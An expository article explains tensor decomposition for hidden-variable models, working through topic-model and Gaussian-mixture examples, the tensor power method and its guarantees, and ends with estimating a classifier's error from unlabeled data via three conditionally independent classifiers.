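# Tensor decomposition for hidden-variable models and for estimating a model's error without labels

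## How can hidden variables be recovered from averages of the data?

Many statistical models explain observed data using an unobserved quantity, called a latent variable. For example, the words of a document depend on its topic, and a patient's symptoms depend on an undiagnosed disease. Tensor decomposition is a family of methods for estimating such models from averages over the data. It can work even when the latent variable's value isn't known for any example.

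Tensor decomposition can be used to find hidden groups in data. For example, given a set of documents, each about one unlabeled topic, it can estimate how common each topic is and which words appear most often in it. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) showed that the same procedure works for this problem and a wide class of others.

Another use is estimating the risk of an existing model, such as a classifier for images of digits. The risk is the model's expected loss on a given distribution of inputs and labels, where the loss is a number that grades one prediction against the correct label. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. Measuring the risk normally requires labeled examples. When a model's training data differs from the data it is used on, which is called a distribution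 shift, the old labeled examples can mislead and new ones may not exist. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, treated the missing label as the latent variable and estimated the risk from unlabeled inputs.

In both problems, several observed quantities, called views, depend on a hidden class. The views are conditionally independent, meaning that once the class is known, seeing one view doesn't help predict the others. Within a class, the average of a product of views therefore equals the product of their averages. Over the whole dataset, the average is a weighted sum of these products, with one term for each class. The task is to separate this sum into its terms.

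### Matching averages instead of maximizing likelihood

A moment is an average of products of observed quantities. The first moment is the ordinary mean, the second uses pairs and the third uses triples. The method of moments estimates a model's parameters by looking for values that make the model's moments match those measured in the data.

Karl Pearson applied the method of moments to a latent variable in 1894. His data, as Hsu (2017) recounts in *Learning latent variable models using tensor decompositions*, were the ratios of forehead width to body length in 1,000 crabs, which may have come from two subspecies. Suppose a share w_1 of the crabs follows a bell curve with mean μ_1 and variance σ_1², and the remaining share w_2 follows one with mean μ_2 and variance σ_2². The mean of the data is then w_1μ_1 + w_2μ_2, and the mean of the squares is w_1(μ_1² + σ_1²) + w_2(μ_2² + σ_2²). Each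 further moment adds an equation, and none of the equations requires knowing which subspecies a crab belongs to. According to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019), Pearson found that the first six moments determine all the parameters.

The more common approach is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With enough data, few methods give more accurate estimates, but the maximum can be hard to compute for latent variable models because their likelihood can have many separate peaks. Rabanser and colleagues (2017) note in *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* that finding the maximum is NP-hard in a variety of settings, so probably no algorithm is fast on every instance.

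In practice, people run expectation-maximization (EM). It starts from a guess at the parameters and computes how probable each hidden class is for each data point under that guess. It then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. No round lowers the likelihood, but EM can be slow and can stop at a local maximum. For mixtures of spherical Gaussian clusters, Hsu reports that EM converges to the truth as the data grow if there are two equally common clusters of unit variance, but that with more clusters it easily gets stuck at local maxima far below the best one. The usual remedy is random restarts, which may take a long time to find a good maximum.

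Matching moments can be computationally intractable too, as Anandkumar and colleagues point out, because it means solving a system of polynomial equations. For Gaussian clusters of arbitrary shape that may lie arbitrarily close together, known methods need moments whose order grows with the number of clusters, and averages of high powers are hard to estimate reliably. Matching moments works well when the second and third moments are enough and have a simple structure. A single Newton-Raphson step on the likelihood, starting from the moment estimate, often gives an estimator that is fast and, with enough data, statistically optimal.

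### The equations for documents with one topic each

The simplest model with this structure describes documents. There are k topics and a vocabulary of d words. Each document has one topic, which is topic i with probability w_i. The model then draws each word in the document independently, using that topic's word probabilities, the vector μ_i. The words are the views, and the topic is the latent variable.

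Each word becomes a vector of length d, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for the first three words of a document are x_1, x_2 and x_3. Among documents on topic i, each of these vectors has average μ_i.

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so vectors and matrices are tensors with one and two indices. The outer product u⊗v of two vectors is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is u(a) times v(b). The outer product of three vectors is a three-way array. A tensor that is a single outer product of vectors is called a rank-one term.

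Now take a document on topic i. The probability that its first word is a and its second is b equals μ_i(a)μ_i(b), because the words are independent given the topic. In the whole collection the topic varies, so the overall probability is the average of this product across topics, with weights w_i. Doing this for every pair of words, and likewise for every triple, gives

M2 = E[x_1⊗x_2] = Σ_i w_i μ_i⊗μ_i

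M3 = E[x_1⊗x_2⊗x_3] = Σ_i w_i μ_i⊗μ_i⊗μ_i

where E denotes the average over documents. On the left are frequencies that anyone can count: an entry of M3 is the share of documents that begin with a particular three words. (Word order has no role in the model, so every triple in a document can contribute to the count.) On the right are the unknown parameters, arranged as k rank-one terms. Finding the terms from their sum is tensor decomposition. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) presents the same steps as a general recipe: find a moment tensor that is a sum of this kind under the model, estimate it from data, and decompose the estimate.

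### Why pairs of words are not enough

M2 does not determine the topics, because different topics can produce the same table of pairs. This is a drawback, since tables of pairs are smaller and easier to estimate than tables of triples, and ordinary matrix algebra applies to them. The two collections of documents below have different topics but the same M2, with a vocabulary of only two words.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
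|---|---|---|
| Topic weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| Probability of word one under each topic | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.275 |
| Chance that one word is word one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that two words are both word one | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chance that three words are all word one | 0.260 | 0.276 |

For collection A the pair entry is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. For B it is 0.36 × 0.9² + 0.64 × 0.275², which is also 0.34. The single-word frequencies are also equal, and with two words in the vocabulary this fixes the entire pair table, so A and B can't be distinguished with any number of two-word documents. They can be distinguished with triples, but the gap is only 0.016, and it takes around 3,000 three-word documents for that gap to reach twice the sampling error.

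Pairs are not enough to determine the model because it has three free numbers (one weight and two word probabilities), and pairs give only two equations. The third moment gives the third equation.

Larger vocabularies give more equations but don't remove the ambiguity. If v_i is μ_i multiplied by the square root of w_i, then M2 is the sum of the v_i⊗v_i, and rotating the v_i among themselves leaves that sum unchanged. M2 therefore determines the subspace that the topic vectors span, but not where they lie in it. Probabilities must be non-negative, which rules out some rotations but not all of them, as A and B show.

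A sum of three-way terms has no such freedom if every w_i is positive and the vectors μ_i are linearly independent, meaning that no topic's word probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Under these mild conditions, triples of words determine the weights and the topics, except for the order of the topics. The order doesn't matter for sorting documents, but it does when the hidden classes are labels with names. Estimating the error exactly also requires a third view. Steinhardt and Liang remark that two views cannot identify the risk exactly, though they could probably bound it from above.

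### Other models with the same structure

Documents are an easy case because each one offers several independent looks at the same topic. In a mixture of Gaussian clusters, every observation x comes with its own draw of the hidden cluster, so there is only one look. An observation is a cluster center μ_i plus noise z. If the noise is spherical, with the same variance σ² in every direction and every cluster, then multiplying x by itself also multiplies the noise by itself, which adds σ² to each diagonal entry of the second moment. In the third moment, terms with one or three copies of z average to zero, and terms with two copies leave σ² times the overall mean. Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *Learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians*, subtract these contributions. With m for the mean of x, I for the identity matrix and e_j for the vector with a 1 in position j, the corrected moments are

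M2 = E[x⊗x] − σ²I

M3 = E[x⊗x⊗x] − σ² Σ_j (m⊗e_j⊗e_j + e_j⊗m⊗e_j + e_j⊗e_j⊗m)

and they equal the same sums of w_i μ_i⊗μ_i and w_i μ_i⊗μ_i⊗μ_i as before. The noise variance comes from the data too. Around their mean, k centers spread out in at most k − 1 directions. If the data have at least k dimensions, there is some direction in which the centers coincide and all the variation is noise, so σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. A similar correction covers clusters with different spherical variances.

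Hsu and Kakade's guarantee holds even when the clusters overlap heavily. It requires only linearly independent centers and spherical noise, whereas earlier guarantees required the centers to lie some minimum number of standard deviations apart, a number that grew with the dimension or the number of clusters. Spherical noise is still a strong assumption, since few real clusters are perfectly round.

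Latent Dirichlet allocation, a popular topic model, lets each document mix several topics. It draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_i per topic. The sum of these parameters, α0, controls the mixing. When α0 is near zero, almost every document has a single topic, and larger values spread each document over more topics. The simple equations no longer hold under mixing, because two words in a document can come from different topics, which adds cross terms to the pair table. These terms are manageable because Dirichlet proportions are nearly independent, linked only by having to sum to one. To correct the pair table, one subtracts the table expected if the two words were unrelated, multiplied by α0/(α0 + 1). The correction for triples is similar but has a few more terms.

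But the analyst has to supply α0. Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues (2014) argue in *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that this is a much weaker requirement than knowing every α_i, and that people sometimes have a reasonable idea of how concentrated their documents are. If the value is wrong, some of the cross terms remain and the moments no longer have the required form. Documents still need only three words each, as in the single-topic model.

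In the general multi-view model, the three views can be different kinds of data, such as an image, a caption and a sound. Each view has its own average for each hidden class, so each term in the third moment combines three different vectors instead of repeating one. Symmetrization multiplies the first view by a matrix that maps its class averages to those of the third view, and does the same for the second view with another matrix. These matrices can be computed without knowing the classes. The matrix for the first view is the table of pair averages between views three and two, multiplied by the inverse of the table between views one and two. Everything that depends on view two or on the class weights cancels in this product. The inverse exists only if the class averages within each view are linearly independent, and views with more dimensions than classes must have their dimension reduced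 first.

These equations use only the class averages, so the views may be discrete or continuous, and their distributions may have any shape. This makes the multi-view form suitable for error estimation, where the views are three sets of scores that a model assigns to the possible labels, because nobody has a trustworthy formula for how such scores are distributed.

Hidden Markov models, a standard tool in speech recognition and biology, are a special case. A hidden state changes at random from one time step to the next, and each step produces an observation that depends only on the current state. Given the present state, the past, present and future observations are independent of each other, so they serve as three views. Decomposing their third moment gives, for each present state, the average present observation and the average next observation. Comparing these averages across states yields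 the transition probabilities. This requires that the transition matrix be invertible, the average observations in each state be linearly independent, and every state occur with positive probability.

### Earlier routes to the decomposition

Most of these equations, and a method for solving them, predate the paper that brought them together. Robert Jennrich devised the method, and Richard Harshman published it in 1970. It collapses the three-way array into two matrices, each a randomly weighted sum of the array's slices, and multiplies one by the inverse of the other. The eigenvectors of the product are the hidden components, up to scale.

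Joseph Chang rediscovered the idea in 1996 for evolutionary trees, where the hidden variable is the DNA letter of an extinct ancestor and the views are the letters of three living species. For collection A, the calculation starts with the documents whose third word is word one. Tabulating their first two words as shares of the whole collection gives a table with rows (0.26, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.08). The full pair table M2 has rows (0.34, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.34). Multiplying the first table by the inverse of the second gives a matrix with rows (0.84, −0.16) and (0.16, 0.16). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities of word one under the two topics. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are the topics, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The same steps on collection B give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.275.

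Chang's result assumed exact frequencies, as if from infinite data. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, proved that a polynomial number of samples is enough, and extended the method to hidden Markov models. They also showed that if the transition matrices may be singular, learning a hidden Markov model is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that computer scientists widely believe has no efficient solution. If that belief is right, the linear independence conditions can't simply be dropped, and no fast method can solve every hidden-variable problem.

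Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues describe much of the structure as implicit in the earlier papers, including those of Chang, Mossel and Roch, and Hsu and Kakade. They added a single symmetric form for all the models and a more robust way to solve it. Jennrich's procedure is fragile with real data because it depends on gaps between eigenvalues. In collection A the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, which are well separated. With dozens of topics and random weights, at least two eigenvalues will probably be close together, and small errors in the measured frequencies then mix up the corresponding topics. Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues trace the problem to the random collapse of the tensor into matrices. The newer method avoids this step by first whitening the data, a change of coordinates that makes the components perpendicular, and then extracting them from the full tensor by power iteration.

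## How does the tensor power method find the parameters, and how accurately?

The tensor power method whitens the estimated moments, finds the components one at a time, and converts each back into a weight and a vector of word probabilities. Collection B, with its two-word vocabulary and topic weights of 0.36 and 0.64, is small enough to follow through every step.

### Whitening

Whitening uses a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, that satisfies WᵀM2W = I. The columns of one such W are the k eigenvectors of M2 with nonzero eigenvalues, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. Let u_i = √w_i Wᵀμ_i be the whitened version of component i. Substituting M2 = Σ_i w_i μ_i⊗μ_i into the condition gives Σ_i u_i⊗u_i = I, which k vectors in k dimensions can satisfy only if they are perpendicular to each other and have length one.

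In collection B, M2 has rows (0.34, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.34), with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.18. Whitening turns a vector (a, b) into (a + b, (a − b)/0.6). The rare topic, (0.9, 0.1), becomes (1, 1.333), and multiplying by √0.36 gives (0.6, 0.8). The common topic, (0.275, 0.725), ends up at (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Collection A has the same M2 and therefore the same W, but its whitened topics are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), the same pair turned by about 8 degrees, so M3 is needed to determine the rotation.

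The number of nonzero eigenvalues of M2 also gives k, the number of hidden classes. In real data no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so analysts look for where the eigenvalues drop close to zero. Cirkovic and Wang (2026) choose the number of topics this way in *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths*.

The method then whitens M3 along all three of its indices, which amounts to replacing every word vector x with Wᵀx before averaging the triple products. The result is a small tensor T with k × k × k entries:

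T = Σ_i w_i (Wᵀμ_i)⊗(Wᵀμ_i)⊗(Wᵀμ_i) = Σ_i λ_i u_i⊗u_i⊗u_i, where λ_i = 1/√w_i

Each Wᵀμ_i equals u_i/√w_i, so three copies contribute a factor of 1/w_i^(3/2). Multiplying by w_i gives λ_i = 1/√w_i, which in collection B is 1.25 for the common topic and 1.667 for the rare one.

### Power iteration

T(I,θ,θ) denotes the vector left after multiplying T by a vector θ along two of its three indices. If θ has coordinate c_i along u_i, that vector is Σ_i λ_i c_i² u_i. Applying the operation to u_i itself gives λ_i u_i, so u_i is an eigenvector of the tensor and λ_i is its eigenvalue. The method picks a random unit vector and repeats

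θ ← T(I,θ,θ) / ‖T(I,θ,θ)‖

Before rescaling, each update squares λ_i c_i, so the ratio between any two components' values is also squared, and the largest value soon becomes much larger than the rest. For example, if the starting vector has coordinate 0.6 along the common topic and 0.8 along the rare one, the values of λ_i c_i are 0.75 and 1.333, a ratio of 0.56.

| Step | Coordinate along common topic | Coordinate along rare topic | Ratio of λ_i c_i | Weight implied by T(θ,θ,θ) |
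|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.921 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.991 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The last column shows the weight w = 1/λ², where the eigenvalue λ is estimated by multiplying T by θ along all three indices. After three steps, it matches the rare topic's weight of 0.36.

The update doesn't require knowing the topics, because T, an array of eight numbers in whitened coordinates, can be computed from the word counts. The same start is (0.96, 0.28) in these coordinates. One update gives (1, 0.583) before rescaling, and later updates approach (0.6, 0.8). Collection A's array differs from B's in only one entry, which is 0 in A and 0.583 in B.

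To undo the whitening, the method multiplies the eigenvector u_i by the pseudoinverse of Wᵀ and then by its eigenvalue λ_i. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that if the moments are exact, the result is exactly μ_i. In the example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.54, 0.06), and multiplying by 1.667 gives the rare topic, (0.9, 0.1). The method then subtracts λ_i u_i⊗u_i⊗u_i from T, a step called deflation, and repeats the process on the remainder. Here the remainder has a single term, which yields the weight 0.64 and the topic (0.275, 0.725).

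### Why the tensor version finds every component

The matrix power method, which repeats θ ← Mθ/‖Mθ‖, multiplies each coordinate by its eigenvalue without squaring the coordinate. It therefore converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue from almost every start, and the other coordinates shrink relative to that eigenvector's coordinate by only a constant factor per step. If two eigenvalues are equal, every linear combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the decomposition isn't unique.

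With a tensor, the iteration converges to the component with the largest λ_i|c_i|, which depends on the starting vector. It can therefore converge to any component, including those with small eigenvalues. It also handles equal eigenvalues, so it works on collection A, whose topics are equally common. *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) lists this as a special advantage of tensors for learning mixtures.

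Tensors have some unwanted eigenvectors. If the iteration starts with coordinates 0.8 and 0.6 along collection B's common and rare topics, both values of λ_i c_i equal 1 and the iteration never moves. But any departure from the tie grows, and a random start has probability zero of producing an exact tie. A near tie takes more iterations to break, which matters when the tensor contains errors.

### Accuracy with estimated moments

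In practice the measured tensor is T̂ = T + E, where E comes from sampling error, and T̂ may have no exact decomposition into perpendicular terms. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore use a robust version of the method that draws L random starts, runs N updates from each, and keeps the endpoint with the largest T̂(θ,θ,θ). After N more updates from there, it records the component, subtracts it from the tensor, and repeats until it has k components.

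Let ε be the size of the error, meaning the largest value of |E(θ,θ,θ)| over all unit vectors θ. Their main theorem has three conditions. The error must satisfy ε ≤ C·λ_min/k, where C is a universal constant and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. N must be at least a constant times log k + log log(λ_max/ε), and L must be at least a polynomial in k times log(1/η). Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the estimates û_i and λ̂_i, in some order, satisfy

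‖û_i − u_i‖ ≤ 8ε/λ_i and |λ̂_i − λ_i| ≤ 5ε

for all k components. For large k, the number of starts needed for each component grows almost linearly with k.

In the proof, the constant C in the first condition is at most 1/51,408, so the error for collection B would have to be below about 0.000012. Measuring T that precisely would take more than a hundred billion three-word documents. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales but not for choosing a sample size.

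Whitening can also increase ε, because dividing by the square root of a small eigenvalue of M2 magnifies errors in the counts. M2 has a small eigenvalue when a topic is rare or nearly a combination of the others. Computing T uses W three times, so if the smallest eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, the error in T can be 1,000 times larger. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this increase could take a million times as much data.

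Each subtraction in deflation leaves a residue that affects the search for later components, but Anandkumar and colleagues show that these residues do not add up. The residue from component i acts mainly along u_i, and its effect on an update shrinks as the overlap between θ and u_i shrinks. That overlap is small when θ is near another component, because the components are perpendicular. After any number of subtractions, the combined error in an update is at most 56ε for any θ, and at most 2ε near a component that the method has not yet found, regardless of k.

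Earlier proofs for these models used matrix steps like Jennrich's, which guaranteed an eigenvalue gap of only about 1/k^2.5, or about 1 in 18,000 for k = 50 topics. The required sample size grew as a power of the inverse gap. These estimates may be pessimistic, though Anandkumar and colleagues report instability in practice. The power method's error bounds contain no such factor, and k matters only through the condition on ε, which adds a lower-order term to the sample size.

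*Online and Differentially-Private Tensor Decomposition* (2016) later relaxed that condition, proving that the robust power method tolerates an error of order λ_min/√k, still with simple random starts. With 100 classes, the new limit is ten times as large, so meeting the condition takes about a hundredth of the data, ignoring constants. Other research suggests that no method using deflation can do better.

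The 2014 theorem also bounds the error of the tensor rebuilt from the estimated components by 55ε. *A Sharp Blockwise Tensor Perturbation Bound for Orthogonal Iteration* (2020) points out that this is no improvement on the measured tensor, whose error is only ε. The criticism is fair if the goal is to remove noise from a tensor, but the goal here is to find the components, which the measured tensor doesn't provide.

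### Computing time and memory

Each update takes about k³ operations. With roughly k^(1+δ) starts for each of k components, where δ is a small positive number, the total is about k^(5+δ), times a logarithmic factor for the number of updates. A simpler method flattens T into a matrix with k rows and k² columns and computes its singular vectors, which takes about k⁴ operations. With 100 classes that is at least 100 times faster. But it fails when two eigenvalues are equal, as in collection A, and it is unstable when they are close. The random starts account for most of the power method's extra operations, and better starting points can reduce the total. In topic modeling, a document that is mostly about one topic makes a good start, because its whitened word counts point roughly toward that topic's component.

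*Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time* (2024) gives a faster algorithm for n × n × n tensors with linearly independent components. It takes about n³ operations, in proportion to the number of entries, as long as the tensor's condition number is reasonably small. The condition number measures how sensitive the decomposition is to errors, and the paper shows that a reasonably small one is realistic to expect.

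To save memory, the method never builds M3, which would have 125 trillion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. T has only a million entries for 100 topics. The method finds W by multiplying M2 by a thin random matrix, and it can compute this product from the word counts of each document. To update θ, it computes Wθ, applies M3 to that vector one document at a time, and multiplies the result by Wᵀ. For a document with count vector c, the main term is c multiplied by the square of the dot product of c and Wθ. Small corrections then remove cases where a word is paired with itself. The computation for each update grows only linearly with the size of the vocabulary and the number of nonzero word counts.

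Cirkovic and Wang reduce the computation further by using only the longest documents. In a long document, the share of each word is close to its underlying probability, so the corrections for repeated words become unnecessary. In their simulations, the reduction was large and the estimates remained accurate. Their guarantee relies on the 2014 theorem, and they note that the power method can fail with positive probability when the number of random starts is fixed.

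### More hidden classes than dimensions

Whitening requires linearly independent components, so there can't be more hidden classes than dimensions. This is rarely a problem for topic models, because vocabularies are large, but it means the method can't handle three clusters of points in a plane. Problems with more components than dimensions are called overcomplete. Without the independence condition, no known efficient method works in every case, because decomposing an arbitrary tensor, or even computing its rank, is NP-hard, as *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) notes.

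One remedy is to combine observations. With a vocabulary of two words, at most two topics can have linearly independent vectors. But if each pair of words counts as one observation, topic i has the vector μ_i⊗μ_i, and the vectors of three topics that give word one probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become linearly independent. The three views then require six words, so the method needs sixth moments, which take much more data to estimate.

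Some sets of components remain dependent even after observations are combined. Smoothed analysis avoids these exceptional cases by assuming small random perturbations to the components. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (2013) proved that products of the perturbed vectors are then far enough from dependent for an efficient algorithm to tolerate sampling error. This holds even when the number of components is a polynomial in the dimension. *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) raised the number of components the method can handle from about n^(ℓ−1) to n^ℓ for tensors with 2ℓ indices in n dimensions. With four indices and 100 dimensions, the limit rises from around 100 components to around 10,000, up to a constant factor.

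Other researchers have used only third moments. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates*, required only that components overlap little, not that they be perpendicular. Their version of the power iteration converges from a good starting point if the number of components grows more slowly than d^1.5. Without one given in advance, their convergence guarantee requires the number to be at most a constant multiple of d. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete third-order tensors with random components.

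The first efficient algorithms for generic overcomplete third-order tensors appeared in 2025, according to *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness*. "Generic" means that the result holds for all but a negligible set of tensors. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (2025) proved that generic fourth-order tensors with up to 2n + 1 components can be decomposed efficiently, and conjectured that the limit is of order n². These results extend the set of exact tensors that can be decomposed quickly, but estimating a model from data also requires a bound on the effect of sampling error, which genericity alone doesn't provide.

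Using higher moments can also relax the assumptions needed about the shape of the data. *Diagonal Gaussian Mixture Models and Higher Order Tensor Decompositions* (2024) uses them to learn Gaussian clusters whose variance differs between coordinates, and its method can handle more clusters than an earlier one based on first and third moments.

### When the model is wrong

If the data don't follow the assumed model, M3 isn't a sum of the expected form, and the difference becomes part of E. Unlike sampling error, this part doesn't shrink as the data grow. The accuracy theorem then applies only if this part is small too. On an arbitrary symmetric tensor, the power method may oscillate instead of converging, although the theorem limits the oscillations when the error is small enough.

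Anandkumar and colleagues report that misspecification affected convergence in their topic-modeling work, but that results can be very reasonable after a dozen or so iterations. This is their experience with one kind of model, so it is weak evidence for others. Cirkovic and Wang say tensor methods for latent Dirichlet allocation are sensitive to the assumption that topic proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, and that newer versions allow more realistic dependence between topics.

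The method returns k components whether or not the model is right. Negative word probabilities, or weights that don't sum to one, can be a sign that the model is wrong, but sampling error also produces them. Cirkovic and Wang replace any invalid topic vector with the nearest valid one, which makes the output usable but removes that sign.

### Comparison with expectation-maximization

When the tensor method appeared, its main advantage over EM was a guarantee of finding the right answer. EM now has such a guarantee for some problems. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a common variant of EM, which takes gradient steps, converges to the truth from a random start. The proof requires that the clusters are well separated and that the fitted model has extra clusters, on the order of m log m for m true ones.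 Earlier proofs of this kind covered only two clusters.

The extra clusters slow the final stage of convergence. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) removes this slowdown with modified gradient methods whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Together these results narrow the theoretical gap but don't close it, because the moment method for spherical clusters needs no minimum separation.

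Tensor decomposition and EM work well together in practice. Gong and Saxena (2025), in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method*, studied collections of time series in which each series comes from one of several hidden systems. They used a tensor decomposition to get initial estimates and refined them with EM. On simulated data with six systems, EM from random starts had the largest errors, and its results varied a lot between runs. The combination had the lowest errors in the weights and in the systems' responses to inputs, and it needed far fewer EM iterations. Its error in the system matrices was about the same as with the tensor method alone.

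The combination also sorted a macaque's reaches in eight directions into three groups, using recordings from the animal's brain but not the directions. The groups corresponded to the directions and closely matched those from models fitted to each direction separately. EM from random starts didn't produce such a close match.

Gong and Saxena used simultaneous diagonalization instead of the power method for the tensor step. This method looks for a single change of coordinates that makes many slices of the whitened tensor diagonal. Using many slices avoids the dependence of Jennrich's procedure on a single random matrix. On simulated mixtures of three systems, simultaneous diagonalization had a lower average error than the power method in 91% of the combinations of series length and number of series. The 2014 paper had suggested this alternative but left open whether it could match the power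 method's guarantees.

Researchers have also used moments to estimate a neural network's parameters before training it. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which this estimate was accurate enough to guarantee that stochastic gradient training starting from it would reach a global optimum.

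## How can a model's error be estimated without labels?

The same decomposition can estimate a model's error by treating the correct label as the hidden class, but only under certain assumptions. Some assumption is necessary because the same unlabeled inputs could occur with many different error rates.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Labeled training data and unlabeled new data may not be enough to determine a model's error rate on the new data. Consider a model that diagnoses an illness whenever the patient has a fever. In its training data, half of the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a fever, so the model is wrong about 20% of patients. At a new hospital, 84% of patients have a fever. Two explanations fit both datasets exactly. Patients with and without a fever may be as likely to be ill as before (75% and 12.5%), which makes the error rate 23%. Or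 90% of patients at the new hospital may be ill, with fevers as common among the ill and the healthy as before, which makes the error rate 12%.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class stay the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) notes that the two can imply different error rates for the same data, so even someone who knows that the shift is one of the two needs a further assumption to choose between them. The paper also proves that no method of estimating accuracy works for every classifier and every kind of shift. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), collecting more unlabeled inputs describes the inputs more precisely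 but cannot determine which of the compatible labelings is the true one.

Under covariate shift, analysts can reweight the old labeled examples to match the new inputs. In the hospital example, patients with a fever get a weight of 0.84/0.6 = 1.4 and the others get 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, which gives the 23%. The weights become very large, or infinite, if the new inputs were rare or absent in training, so reweighting works only for small shifts. Another approach assumes that a single model in the chosen family gives the correct label probabilities on both distributions, but the family often contains no such model. Both approaches depend on an assumption that nobody can check without new labels, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

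### Partially specified models

A partially specified model constrains some aspects of a distribution and leaves the rest open. In linear regression, for example, one might assume only that y = β·x + v, where the noise v averages zero for every input x. The noise could be skewed, or larger for some inputs than for others. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging removes the noise and leaves E[xy] = E[xxᵀ]β, which one can solve for β if the matrix E[xxᵀ] is invertible. The same β minimizes the squared prediction error even if the distribution of inputs changes.

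Steinhardt and Liang trace this way of thinking to econometrics, where Anderson and Rubin in 1949, and later Sargan and Hansen, used moment equations to identify causal effects when they had no formula for the likelihood. Machine learning researchers had mostly used the method of moments to avoid the local maxima of a likelihood they could write down.

In risk estimation without labels, we assume that certain quantities are independent given the missing label. Unlike the covariate shift assumption, this one is at least partly testable, because some of its consequences are visible in unlabeled data.

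Part of the motivation was AI safety. In a workshop talk, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) pointed out that the usual theory covers test data that resemble the training data, but not large changes such as disasters and attacks. They also worried about models with low average error. If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs, an adversary, or an agent that maximizes the model's output, could push the system toward those inputs. A learned system can also be very confident in its mistakes on unfamiliar data, and safety checks that depend on it then fail without warning. Estimating the risk may be possible even where accurate prediction is hopeless, since the estimate only has to come out high. The system could then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

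### Three classifiers and no labels

The simplest case is hard predictions, where each classifier names one class and gives no scores. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records, where several observers record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. They assumed that the observers' errors are independent given the truth, and estimated each observer's error rates using EM, which they called slow but sure.

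With two classes, a short calculation can replace EM. Suppose that both classes are equally common, and that each of three classifiers is as likely to be wrong on one class as on the other. Labels and predictions are either +1 or −1. Let a_v be the average product of classifier v's prediction and the true label, which equals twice its accuracy minus one. We can't compute a_v without labels, but we can compute the average product of any two classifiers' predictions. For the first two classifiers, this average is E12, which equals twice their rate of agreement minus one.

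| Classifiers | Rate of agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | E12 = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | E13 = 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | E23 = 0.24 |

Independence given the label means that E12 = a1a2, and likewise for the other pairs. Therefore

a1² = E12·E13/E23 = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

so a1 is 0.8, and the first classifier's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

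Pairs of predictions are enough here because there are only three unknowns. If the class frequencies and the error rates within each class are unconstrained, there are seven unknowns. Single predictions and pairs then give six equations, and triples give the seventh.

The formula can also reveal that an assumption is false. Agreement rates of 90%, 90% and 80% are possible, but they would give the first classifier an accuracy of more than 100%, so at least one assumption would have to be false. Passing this check doesn't prove that the assumptions are true.

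*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same formula for weak supervision, where cheap but unreliable sources supply the training labels. Its bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/a_min⁵, where a_min is the smallest a_v in absolute value. If the worst classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, a_min halves and the bound becomes 32 times larger. Offsetting that increase would take about 1,000 times as much data.

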